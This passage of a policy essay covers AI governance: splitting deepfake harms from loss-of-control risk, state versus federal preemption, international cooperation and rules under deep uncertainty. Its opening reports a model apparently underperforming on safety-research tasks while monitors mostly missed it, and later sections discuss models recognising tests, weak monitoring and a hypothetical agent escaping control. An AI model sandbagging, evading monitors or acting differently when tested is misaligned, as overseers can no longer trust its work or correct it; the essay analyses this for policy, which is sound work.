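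The drop coincided with signs that the model had ethical doubts about the tasks, some of which involved teaching models to evade monitoring. OpenAI wrote that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right. It did not find the exact cause of the drop, so the result doesn't prove that the model was pursuing a plan of its own. But the monitoring systems mostly missed the behaviour, and a company that relies on models for safety research could receive poor work for months without knowing.

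A law like the Take It Down Act cannot address this problem. Nobody misused the model, no victim could request a removal, and a prosecutor would have no one to charge. Researchers found the problem only because they had full access, suspected something was wrong, and ran a carefully matched comparison.

The best argument for separate institutions is that present harms and possible future dangers call for different work. The FTC knows how to deal with complaints from the public, but it would need different staff to examine a model's training. An agency that receives thousands of complaints about present harm may also postpone work on a danger that no one has complained about. Victims need open procedures, but publishing the details of a dangerous capability test can help attackers.

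Handling different risks in separate laws also has political advantages. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that presenting AI safety as a matter of human survival can turn people who doubt that danger against safety measures in general. The Senate passed the Take It Down Act, which protects victims of deepfakes, by unanimous consent, and senators did not have to agree about superintelligence to support it. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, which concerned catastrophes. If one bill had covered both risks, disagreement about catastrophes could have blocked the protections for deepfake victims.

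The case for common duties is that developers face both kinds of danger with the same models, computers and staff. Both require secure weights, records, outside access, incident reports and a way to stop a model. If two agencies demanded separate reports on one incident, they would waste the time of the people handling it, and each agency might learn about only part of the problem.

Both arguments can be right, because one is about who has the expertise and the other is about what developers have to do. A government could set one group of duties for developers of the most capable models, send every incident report to a single office and let specialist teams investigate. Sexual deepfakes would mostly remain with prosecutors, the FTC and the platforms.

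Community norms, ethical standards and laws should divide AI risks according to whether society can absorb some failures while it improves the rules. This is a better dividing line than time. Biological weapons count as misuse, but they resemble loss of control more than they resemble deepfakes, since one failure could kill many people and punishment afterwards would come too late.

| Risk | Community norms | Standards | Laws | Who leads now, and how well |
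|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual deepfakes | Shun people who make them and the tools they use | Hash-matching, so that removed pictures don't return | Punish publishers and require removal within 48 hours | Law; it reaches persistent offenders and large sites, but few isolated cases |
| Cyberattacks | Report flaws privately and give makers time to fix them | Restrict the most capable models to vetted users | Punish attackers and make software companies handle flaws | Company policies; they buy defenders time, until one developer defects |
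| Biological weapons | Suppliers share warnings about suspicious orders | Keep the list of dangerous sequences and the screening software up to date | Require every seller to screen orders and customers | Voluntary standards; law should lead, because one careless seller is enough |
| Loss of control | Publish failures and let outsiders examine models | Develop evaluations and revise them often | Require records, incident reports, inside access and a tested way to stop a model | Developers' own practice; it adapts quickly, but outsiders can't yet check it reliably |

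## Should states, nations or international bodies make the rules?

A government that wants a law against an AI risk may not be the best one to pass it. California, New York and Illinois have each written a law for frontier developers, the EU has written one for 27 countries, and some members of Congress want a single American law. Long before AI, economists studied a similar question when they asked which public services a city, a province or a national government should provide.

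### When one rule beats several

The economist Wallace Oates set out the decentralisation theorem in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). If a policy affects only the people who live where it applies, and a central government can't provide it more cheaply, then letting each place choose its own policy works at least as well as imposing one on all of them. Places differ in what they want, so a uniform policy suits some of them badly.

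Suppose two states regulate chatbots, with strictness measured from 0 to 10. Voters in the first state want 2 and voters in the second want 8. Each state's loss is the square of the distance between the rule it gets and the rule it wants, so large mismatches hurt much more than small ones. If a national legislature sets a shared rule of 5, each state is 3 points from what it wants, for a total loss of 18 (9 + 9). If each state sets its own rule, the total loss is zero.

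Separate rules look worse if the laxer state's choice harms its neighbour, for instance because companies move there and sell across the border. If the harm is k for each of the 6 points between the two rules, separate rules lead to a loss of 6k while the loss from the shared rule is still 18, so the shared rule is better once k exceeds 3. k is close to zero when a state agency buys poor software for its own offices, because almost all the harm stays within the state, but it is very large when a developer releases a model that helps people make biological weapons.

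The example also assumes that the national legislature chooses the midpoint. If it instead displaced both states' rules without replacing them, it would in effect set a shared rule of 0, giving a total of 68 (4 + 64). Many American states feared that outcome in 2025.

### Can Washington remove state laws?

Congress can displace state laws, which lawyers call preemption. A federal law may set a floor, which lets stricter state laws stand, or a ceiling, which doesn't. The 2025 proposal was more drastic than either because it would have stopped states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years and put almost no federal rules in their place.

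On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium from a budget bill. Hung (2026), in *State Autonomy in AI Governance*, calls this a clear rejection but sees lasting pressure to centralise authority. Supporters tried again that autumn with the annual defence bill. In a letter, 36 state attorneys general from both parties asked Congress to refuse (National Association of Attorneys General, *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban*, 2025). In December the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, conceded that the defence bill wasn't the right place for the measure, according to Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle*.

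President Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court. It also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund. An executive order instructs federal agencies and can't repeal a state's law, so this one relies on lawsuits and withheld funding.

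The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has contested each step. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes its dispute with the Federal Trade Commission, which proposed a policy statement on state AI laws in July 2026. Under the proposal, a federal regulatory scheme would override a law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. EPIC answered that the agency has no power to preempt state law.

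Colorado passed one of the broadest state AI laws in 2024. It required companies that build or use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that mainly requires companies to tell people about their use of AI. EPIC complained that the new version dropped many important requirements for safety and testing.

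The lawsuits may have hastened this retreat, but they can't fully explain it, because Polis had reservations when he signed the original law and legislators had already postponed it in 2025. The 2024 law was also the kind that, by Oates's theorem, should be left to a state. Most of the people it protected were Coloradans, and Coloradans would bear much of the burden if it proved too heavy and could change the law.

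In Utah, the federal government stopped a state AI bill with a letter. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator, had proposed requiring large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days. A House committee approved the bill without dissent. On 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill then died in the Senate. Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in a primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, so Republican voters in his district didn't punish him for the bill.

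### What does a patchwork cost?

The most quoted figure in favour of preemption comes from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which lobbies for companies such as Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. CCIA's *$600 Billion AI Abundance Dividend from Federal Preemption of State Laws* (2025) estimated that removing state AI rules would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, with about $561 billion coming from extra tax revenue and $39 billion from cheaper government purchasing. Trevor Wagener, the group's chief economist, assumes that companies would adopt AI faster without state rules, and that this would raise productivity and therefore tax revenue.

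Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) points out that the assumptions about adoption and productivity are CCIA's own. The results depend heavily on them. In another analysis for the association, Wagener estimated the gain at up to $269 billion over a decade, at most $204 billion of it from taxes. Both figures measure only the federal budget and leave out any harm that state laws prevent, so they can't show whether the country would be better off.

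By CCIA's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131 of them. A small company can't easily follow that many new laws, though many of them won't apply to a given firm.

Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce makes a better argument, which doesn't depend on a forecast. He says a company operating nationwide is in effect bound by the most restrictive state law. In the example, if companies follow the stricter state's rule everywhere, voters who wanted 2 get 8. Their loss is 36, twice the total loss under a shared rule of 5, and they had no vote on the rule. This is most likely where a company can't vary its product by state. A company can show a notice only to users in Colorado, but it trains a model once for everybody, so a strict state law on training would in practice apply to the whole country.

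Laws can also conflict. At a debate in Washington on 1 December 2026, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, gave the example of laws that require companies to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect or keep. Suppose a chatbot company checks a user's driving licence to confirm that she is an adult. Keeping a copy may break a privacy law, but without one the company may be unable to prove later that it made the check. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that Schruers also warned of small firms withdrawing from states where compliance is too hard.

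The conflict is real, but it's a weak argument for the current federal proposals. Both the White House's March 2026 legislative framework and the main House bill would let states keep their laws protecting children, so companies would still face the conflict. A federal law that defined what counts as proof of age would help more.

At the same debate, Alan Butler, EPIC's director, agreed that Congress should lead but wanted it to match the strongest state protections. Courts could then settle direct conflicts between state and federal law in the usual way. Fiefia argued that states act as "laboratories of democracy" whose experiments give Congress something to build on. The New York State Senate's *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off* argues more bluntly that the choice is between state laws and almost no lasting federal law, not between a patchwork and a coherent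 federal law. That fairly described the 2025 moratorium but is less true of the bill that Congress has been discussing since the summer.

### From a ceiling to a floor

Obernolte and Trahan's draft Great American AI Act would have set duties for frontier developers and, for three years, blocked state laws "specifically regulating the development of" any AI model. The draft defined development as anything a developer does or directs before deployment (DLA Piper, *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The clause would have reached well beyond catastrophic risk. Among the laws it would affect, Trahan's office named a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on watermarks (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter warning that technology companies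 would use the clause in court to strike down state laws.

The lawyer Charlie Bullock liked the draft's federal rules but disliked its preemption of state laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, argues that only the federal government has the staff, experience and legal authority to supervise companies on this scale. His example is Illinois, which requires outside audits but gives no agency explicit power to write detailed rules for auditors. Because the developer chooses and pays its auditor, auditors may compete to be the least demanding. A federal agency could license them and set minimum requirements. He concedes that this depends on officials who want to do the job well, and he doubts that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick would make it a priority.

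His remedy was for federal law to preempt state rules only in the areas it covers. Congress would remove state rules on audits, for example, only if it created federal ones. This is the cost condition in Oates's theorem, since a central government that can do a job better has a reason to do it even when local preferences differ.

Obernolte and Trahan moved in this direction on 23 July, when they introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) to replace the part of the draft about the most advanced models. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office sets out the Act's duties, which increase with the developer's size.

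| Developer | Added duties |
|---|---|
| Any that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model and report critical safety incidents |
| Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, and have an independent audit every year |
| Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development over three years | Hire a licensed outside body that continually assesses whether the developer reduces catastrophic risk enough |

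The act's maximum fine of $1 million would apply to each day of a violation, whereas California's maximum applies once. A developer that broke the act for 30 days could therefore owe up to $30 million for a single violation. States would lose some power to write rules, but their attorneys general could choose to receive the reports and enforce the federal rules.

The act would also let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last at most 45 days, and a final one 90 days unless the secretary renewed it on new findings. The developer could demand a hearing and go to court. Federal officials could not restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way, which would rule out another improvised order like the letter that took Anthropic's Fable 5 offline in June.

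In return, Section 9 of the July bill would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and incident reporting. Despite the word "new", Trahan's office wrote that the clause was aimed at existing statutes such as those of California, New York and Illinois. States would keep their general laws, rules on how people and companies use AI, protections for minors and control over what their own agencies buy.

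On 19 November Trahan published a new outline that turns the ceiling into a floor, so that state laws more protective than the federal act would survive and weaker ones would be overridden. The earlier example can show what this changes if we adjust how it measures harm. There, the harm disappeared once the two states' rules matched, which suits a harm caused by companies moving to the laxer state. But matching rules don't make a dangerous model safe, so suppose instead that the stricter state suffers harm of k for every point by which its neighbour's rule falls short of 8.

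| Arrangement | Rules in the two states | Total cost if k = 4 | Total cost if k = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each state decides | 2 and 8 | 24 | 120 |
| Ceiling: one rule of 5 for both | 5 and 5 | 30 | 78 |
| Floor of 5 | 5 and 8 | 21 | 69 |
| One rule of 8 for both | 8 and 8 | 36 | 36 |

The floor always costs 9 less than the ceiling, because the ceiling forces the stricter state to loosen its rule and makes nobody safer. CCIA objects that the floor makes companies follow two rules instead of one. By this measure, the ceiling is better only if the extra compliance costs more than 9. It probably doesn't for frontier developers, which are few and have large legal departments, but it might for thousands of small firms that use AI in hiring.

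The bottom row is close to Butler's proposal that Congress match the strongest state law. It is expensive when the harm is moderate, but it is the cheapest of the four once k passes 9. That supports a single strict national rule against catastrophes, not against every harm.

A floor is also hard to apply, because somebody has to decide which law is "more protective". If the federal act gave a company 15 days to report any critical incident, and a state required a report within 24 hours but only when somebody had died, the state's rule would be faster but narrower. A judge could compare the two laws as a whole, or keep the 24-hour deadline for deaths and apply the federal rule to everything else. The second approach preserves more protection, and Congress could write it into the act instead of leaving it to litigation. Trahan had not published the full text by the end of November.

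The bill may also lose its Republican sponsor because of the change. In July, Jay Obernolte's office promised a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Lau, Frame and colleagues write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Obernolte has not accepted the new version, citing Politico, and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats will control both houses from January, but they will need the president's signature or enough Republican votes to override a veto. None of the three speakers at the December debate was confident that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year.

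### Dividing authority by the reach of the risk

On 22 November the National Governors Association, which represents governors of both parties, proposed as a general principle that the federal government should deal with national and international risks that arise as companies develop AI. States would govern how people and organisations use AI, within the states' existing responsibilities. Maryland's Wes Moore and North Carolina's Josh Stein, both Democrats, led the work with the Republicans Mike Braun of Indiana and Spencer Cox of Utah.

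*‘Humans must stay in control’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the governors also want safeguards to match credible evidence of risk, with regular reviews, and want federal and state rules to avoid duplication and conflict. They support independent safety reviews of advanced models and compulsory reports of serious incidents. The National Governors Association's *Governors Call for AI Action* (2026) adds that the principles should help states make their own laws more consistent. New York and Illinois have already begun to do that without Congress by borrowing from California's SB 53.

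The proposal fits Oates's theorem well. A risk that crosses borders goes to the larger government, and a risk that stays within a state remains with the people who bear it. According to National Law Review's *The Politics of AI Regulation* (2026), the White House drew a similar line in its March framework. It argued that states shouldn't regulate AI development, because it is inherently interstate, but should keep their general powers to protect children and consumers and prevent fraud.

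The two sides draw a similar line but disagree about what Washington should do with its share. That matters because giving a risk to a larger government helps only if that government acts on it. The governors want outside reviews of advanced models, while the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework would also stop states from penalising a developer when somebody else breaks the law with its model. Under that rule, a state could prosecute a man who made sexual deepfakes of his neighbour but might be unable to penalise the company that sold him the tool.

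Rules on AI development don't always address national risks, either. A Texas law that took effect in 2026 forbids people to develop AI that encourages suicide, self-harm or crime, but the people it is meant to protect are all in one state. A law professor told AP in *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026) that a federal law based on the framework could override parts of the Texas code and leave others in force. It may be better to let states make the rules that a company can follow in one state without changing its product everywhere. A chatbot company can add a filter or a crisis line for users in Texas, so Texas can decide whether to require them. If the company could comply only by training the whole model differently, every other state would have an interest in the rule.

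Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026) mocked the governors for wanting to help regulate something they admit they don't understand. The criticism applies equally to Congress. States that lack expertise have a reason to leave frontier model testing to a better-staffed agency, as the governors propose, but they don't need to know how a model works to punish fraud.

Overlap is also sometimes harmless. Federal and state laws both cover sexual deepfakes, which gives victims two ways to seek help. Because those laws mostly forbid the same conduct, a company or user who obeys one seldom breaks another.

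### Which rules need the whole world?

The governors left international cooperation to the federal government, and the American constitution forbids states to make treaties. National governments face the same choice as the states between keeping their own rules and agreeing on shared ones.

Dennis, Clare and colleagues (2024), in *What Should Be Internationalised in AI Governance?*, suggest four factors that give countries a reason to cooperate.

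1. Cross-border externalities are harms that one country's choices cause in another, like the harm k in the example.
2. Regulatory arbitrage is a danger between countries as well as within one.
3. Uneven governance capacity means that some countries have the experts and money to supervise AI and others don't.
4. Interoperability matters for shared tools, since a hidden mark that identifies an AI-generated picture is of little use in a country whose software can't read it.

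Oates's theorem covers the first factor, and the last partly reflects his condition about cost. Uneven capacity is a new consideration, because a country that wants a strict rule may be unable to enforce it alone. Dennis and colleagues applied the four factors to nine policy areas and found strong benefits from international governance in five, and lower or mixed benefits in the other four.

| Area | Benefit of international governance | Examples of rules in late 2026 |
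|---|---|---|
| Oversight of companies that rent out computing power | Strong | American restrictions on Chinese developers that use overseas data centres |
| Content provenance (showing where a picture or text came from) | Strong | EU duty to mark AI-generated content, and a Californian law on watermarks |
| Model evaluations | Strong | Voluntary tests by an American government centre, and EU duties for the most capable models |
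| Incident monitoring | Strong | Separate duties to report in the EU and some American states |
| Risk management protocols | Strong | Voluntary commitments from Seoul, and the EU's code of practice |
| Data privacy | Lower or mixed | The EU's GDPR and separate national and state laws |
| Data provenance (showing where training data came from) | Lower or mixed | Published summaries of training data in the EU and California |
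| Chip distribution | Lower or mixed | American export controls |
| Bias mitigation | Lower or mixed | The EU's AI Act, and an Indian standard on fairness |

Much of the work in the five strong areas is gathering information, such as who is using a large data centre or what went wrong in an incident. Countries can share this information even when they disagree about what to do with it. Rules on privacy and fairness depend more on each society's values, so a common rule would be far from what many societies want.

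The ranking measures the benefits of cooperation, which may be large even where agreement is unlikely. For example, Dennis and colleagues see strong benefits from international governance of computing providers, but the United States is acting on its own to hold back a rival. Lau and colleagues report that on 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule against a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips through data centres in other countries.

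No world legislature can overrule a reluctant country as Congress can overrule a state. In the original example, if k is 4, the stricter country loses 24 under separate rules and the laxer one loses nothing, while each loses 9 under a shared rule of 5. The shared rule leaves the stricter country better off by 15 and the laxer one worse off by 9. The two countries gain overall, but the laxer one will refuse unless it receives something worth at least 9. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer dealt with this problem through a fund that helps poorer countries pay for compliance. An AI agreement could offer help with testing, access to defensive tools or cheaper computing power.

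The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security shows how far governments got without such a bargain. On 9 November six countries, including France and Canada, signed it with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the text contains no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although Google and Meta had accepted outside evaluation in the White House Accord six weeks earlier.

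Dennis and colleagues found strong benefits in both testing and incident alerts, so the signatories chose their subjects well. But most frontier AI companies are American or Chinese. An agreement that neither government has joined can bind those companies only if they sign it themselves or if the six countries make its promises a condition of selling there.

Two weeks later, on 23 November, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, went much further, calling for the world to agree within a year on a global framework to manage AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The UN includes every country that the Paris Call missed, and it would give a seat to poorer countries that had no part in writing the frontier laws. But Guterres leaves office at the end of December, and a year is very little time. The EU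 needed more than three years to agree on its AI Act, even though its governments already share a parliament and a court.

Governments could reach a narrower agreement on incidents sooner. Suppose an AI agent escapes the control of its American developer and disrupts a hospital in Brazil, injuring patients. The developer may have to tell California within 15 days and, if it sells the model in Europe, the EU's AI Office as well. None of these laws requires anyone to tell Brazil. Governments could agree on what counts as a serious incident, how quickly to warn an affected country and which office receives the warning, while each decides for itself how to punish the developer.

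## How can a risk be governed when its size is unknown?

Governments could agree to warn one another about AI incidents without agreeing on how dangerous AI is. Most other rules are harder to settle without that agreement, because legislators have to decide how much cost and delay to impose on developers, and that depends on how likely the harm is. Experts' estimates of how likely humans are to lose control of AI differ widely, and nobody can show whose is right. People who want strict rules and people who want none both cite this uncertainty to support their case.

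### Risk and deep uncertainty

Regulators mostly deal with risks they can measure. European meat inspectors look for bacteria such as Salmonella, and farmers and abattoirs share what they know about each animal. Inspectors examine an animal more closely if something suggests a danger. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, uses meat inspection to explain how risk-based regulation works, and argues that this kind of regulation doesn't suit every AI technology. Some AI technologies present deep uncertainty, which means nobody can calculate how likely the bad outcomes are or how much damage they would do.

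In 1921 the economist Frank Knight distinguished risks whose probability can be measured from uncertainties whose probability can't. An insurer can price fire cover because thousands of houses burn down every year. If one expert puts the chance of a disastrous loss of control over AI within ten years at 1% and another at 30%, no record of past cases can show who is closer.

Fry also objects that measuring risk requires choosing whose interests count. A regulator who counts deaths will overlook people refused a loan by a faulty program. Fry is right, but a regulator who refuses to estimate anything makes the same choice without admitting it, since leaving things alone also favours somebody.

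Even when a risk is deeply uncertain, legislators can base rules on what experts agree about. Experts whose estimates of the odds differ thirtyfold may still agree that a model with internet access can do more damage than one without it, and that a company can withdraw a product but can't recall published weights.

### Too early or too late

David Collingridge explained in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) why governments often fail to control a technology in time. While it is new, they could change it easily but don't know what harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, factories, jobs and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was the car. In the 1900s, a British royal commission thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from unsurfaced roads. By the time people understood the smog and congestion cars cause,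 planners had built cities around driving.

The problem of governing a risk whose size is unknown is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge. He didn't think better forecasting would solve it. He advised decision makers to assume they would be wrong, and so to prefer choices they could easily reverse and whose failures they would notice early.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired, calls the AI version the "evidence dilemma". According to the summary in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026), governments that act too early may entrench weak or badly aimed rules, while those that wait for fuller evidence may leave people exposed to harm. Collingridge worried mainly that the technology would become hard to change. The evidence dilemma also covers rules that become hard to change, as America's 1984 computer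 crime law did.

Xavier also describes the OECD's scenarios for AI up to 2030, which range from a plateau to faster progress than today's. The OECD assigned them no probabilities and thought the evidence too weak to rule any of them out. A government therefore has to ask which rules would be tolerable in every scenario, rather than choose the rule that fits the most likely one.

### How well can anyone measure the danger?

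One of the most detailed attempts to measure AI risk is Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published on 14 August and covering the company's models up to 15 July. Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February.

Part of Anthropic's argument is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting everything a model does is "very unlikely". It gives four reasons, each of which it thinks makes such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely": its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes that staff deliberately designed to produce bad models, the way it trained the current models, and its tests of them. Together, these four modest arguments make a strong one only if they don't share the same mistakes. A model that recognises tests could mislead Anthropic on several of these points at once,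 and the company acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Grading a danger in words can hide disagreement about how likely it is. In 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, later asked the colleagues who had agreed to that sentence what odds they had had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

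METR, the nonprofit that helped Anthropic with its first scaling policy, reviewed the section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do much harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

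The review had limits too. Jurkovic and her colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it removed nothing. METR had used similar reasoning in October 2025, when it agreed, partly because of their limited abilities, that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk of sabotage. This kind of reassurance weakens as models become more capable.

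METR had much better access when it studied how far AI is speeding up AI research at Anthropic, because it received internal data and interviewed staff. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, which counts against the OECD's slowest scenario. Even so, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic withheld from publication has "multiple plausible interpretations", and researchers on both sides remained very unsure how to combine it.

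In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Such a threshold is of limited use if the company and its best-informed reviewer can't agree on whether it has been crossed.

Outsiders can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing what drives the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster. That risk is real, and it is a reason to show the evidence to a regulator in confidence, but not to withhold it from everyone outside the company.

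Some errors in estimating risk are more ordinary. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that the classifiers meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Any estimate of the danger in those months that assumed the filters were working everywhere would have been wrong. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports the company's warning that test results can also change with the order of the answers in a multiple-choice question.

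### Precaution, proof or paying to learn

People who accept that the measurements are this poor still disagree about what to do. Some would act before the evidence is complete, some would wait until it is, and some would first require developers to produce it.

The best-known statement of the precautionary principle is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a UN conference on the environment in 1992. Under the declaration, governments should not put off cost-effective measures merely because the science is uncertain when damage may be serious or irreversible. Under a stronger version of the principle, the developer must first prove that a product is safe.

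The case for precaution is that a government can end a needless delay but cannot undo a catastrophe caused by a model it allowed. If it delays a harmless model by six months, people lose only six months of benefits. The people who would profit from a model can also best afford to investigate it, so it seems fair to give them the burden of proving it safe.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein replied that precautions can also harm people. Japan shut down its nuclear reactors after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and electricity became more expensive. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated that the resulting cut in home heating caused more deaths than the accident itself. AI safeguards can also do harm. In a public reply quoted in Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei conceded that Anthropic's biological filters block enough legitimate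 requests that biologists joke about them. Fourie (2025) complains in *Deciding How to Respond* that the EU's AI Act has no mechanism for weighing a system's benefits to society against its risks.

Sunstein's objection counts more against the strong version of the precautionary principle than against the Rio version, which covers only serious or irreversible damage and cost-effective measures. The strong version would also ban highly capable models in practice, because if METR is right about the state of the evidence, no developer could now prove that such a model is free of dangerous misalignment. Some people want such a ban, but they should argue for it explicitly.

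Those who want evidence before regulation worry that early rules will target the wrong thing. OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages and published the full model after seeing no strong evidence of misuse. If a legislature had banned text generators of that size, the ban would now cover trivial programs, and someone would have to persuade legislators to repeal it. False alarms also make people less likely to trust a real one.

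If regulators demand evidence of a risk before they act, the evidence may come only from a disaster. AI companies also hold most of the information, and they may not volunteer it. For decades, tobacco companies knew more about smoking and cancer than they told the public. Demanding evidence is reasonable only if somebody has a duty to collect it and share it with others.

The answer also depends on what counts as evidence. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) argue in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that policymakers should consider simulations, attempts to make models misbehave, and the history of other technologies, as well as harm that has already happened. Randomised trials can set the standard of proof in medicine, but the science of testing AI is too young to provide a similar standard.

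They propose policies that generate evidence, such as duties to report accidents, publish safety practices and let outsiders check them. California's SB 53 follows much of this advice. These duties cost little and are useful whether the danger turns out to be large or small. Critics who favor more caution reply that studying a problem can become a substitute for dealing with it, and that the harm may occur while the government is still collecting reports.

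### A worked example

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an AI risk is serious, in which case it will do harm worth 100 unless somebody prevents it. A strict rule costs 12 and prevents the harm. A reporting duty costs 2 and reveals whether the risk is serious, and the government then adopts the strict rule only if it is needed. The chance that a serious harm strikes before the evidence arrives is q.

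| Policy | Cost if the risk is serious (20%) | Cost if it isn't (80%) | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 | 20 |
| Strict rule now | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Reporting duty first | 14, or 102 if the harm strikes first | 2 | 4.4 + 17.6q |

If the evidence always arrives in time, reporting first costs 4.4, compared with 12 for the strict rule. The two costs are equal when q is about 43%, since 4.4 + 17.6 × 0.43 is roughly 12. The government should ask for reports first if q is lower than that and adopt the strict rule at once if it is higher.

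This depends heavily on the size of the harm. If a serious risk would cost 10,000 instead of 100, and the rule still cost 12, reporting first would be better only if q were below about 0.4%. Collecting evidence before acting is therefore sensible for chatbots that give bad tax advice but dangerous for biological weapons.

The 20% chance that the risk is serious was an assumption, and under deep uncertainty people dispute that number. The next table keeps the harm at 100, sets q at 25% and varies that chance. The last column gives each policy's largest regret, the most by which its cost could exceed that of the best of the three.

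| Policy | 5% chance | 20% chance | 50% chance | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 5 | 20 | 50 | 38 |
| Strict rule now | 12 | 12 | 12 | 8.3 |
| Reporting duty first | 3.7 | 8.8 | 19 | 7 |

Reporting first has the lowest expected loss for anyone who puts the chance between about 3% and 29%, so two people who put it at 5% and 20% can support the same policy without settling their disagreement. Someone who puts it at 50% should prefer the strict rule. Reporting first has the smallest regret over this range, but only narrowly, and the strict rule would have less regret if the range extended to 60%.

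The example favors reporting because it assumes that the reports reveal the truth. If they missed one serious risk in five, the expected loss from reporting first at a 20% chance would rise from 8.8 to about 11.4, nearly as much as under the strict rule. METR's doubts about whether Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk suggest that, for misalignment, reports may miss more than one in five.

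A government can also start strict and relax later. Suppose it adopts the rule and the reporting duty together, and saves half the cost of the rule by lifting it when the evidence is reassuring. The expected cost is then 9.2 whatever q is. That is always lower than the expected cost of a permanent strict rule, and lower than that of reporting first when q is above about 27%. But the saving depends on the government lifting the rule, which governments don't always do.

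Governments can also lower q by setting short reporting deadlines. A duty to report near misses within days produces evidence sooner than a yearly summary does, which makes the reporting policy safer.

### Tools for changing course

Incident reporting belongs mainly in law, because a company that publishes its failures looks worse than rivals that hide theirs. American aviation has a good model. Since 1976, pilots and other staff have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report to NASA within ten days. Some AI laws already require incident reports, but few developers will describe a near miss candidly to an office that might help to fine them.

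Bommasani and colleagues add that regulators can learn from reports where to use their existing powers, and legislators can learn where no regulator has the power to act. The number of reports has to be compared with how much people use AI, though. If incidents rise from 100 a month to 150 while use of AI agents triples, the number of incidents per use has halved.
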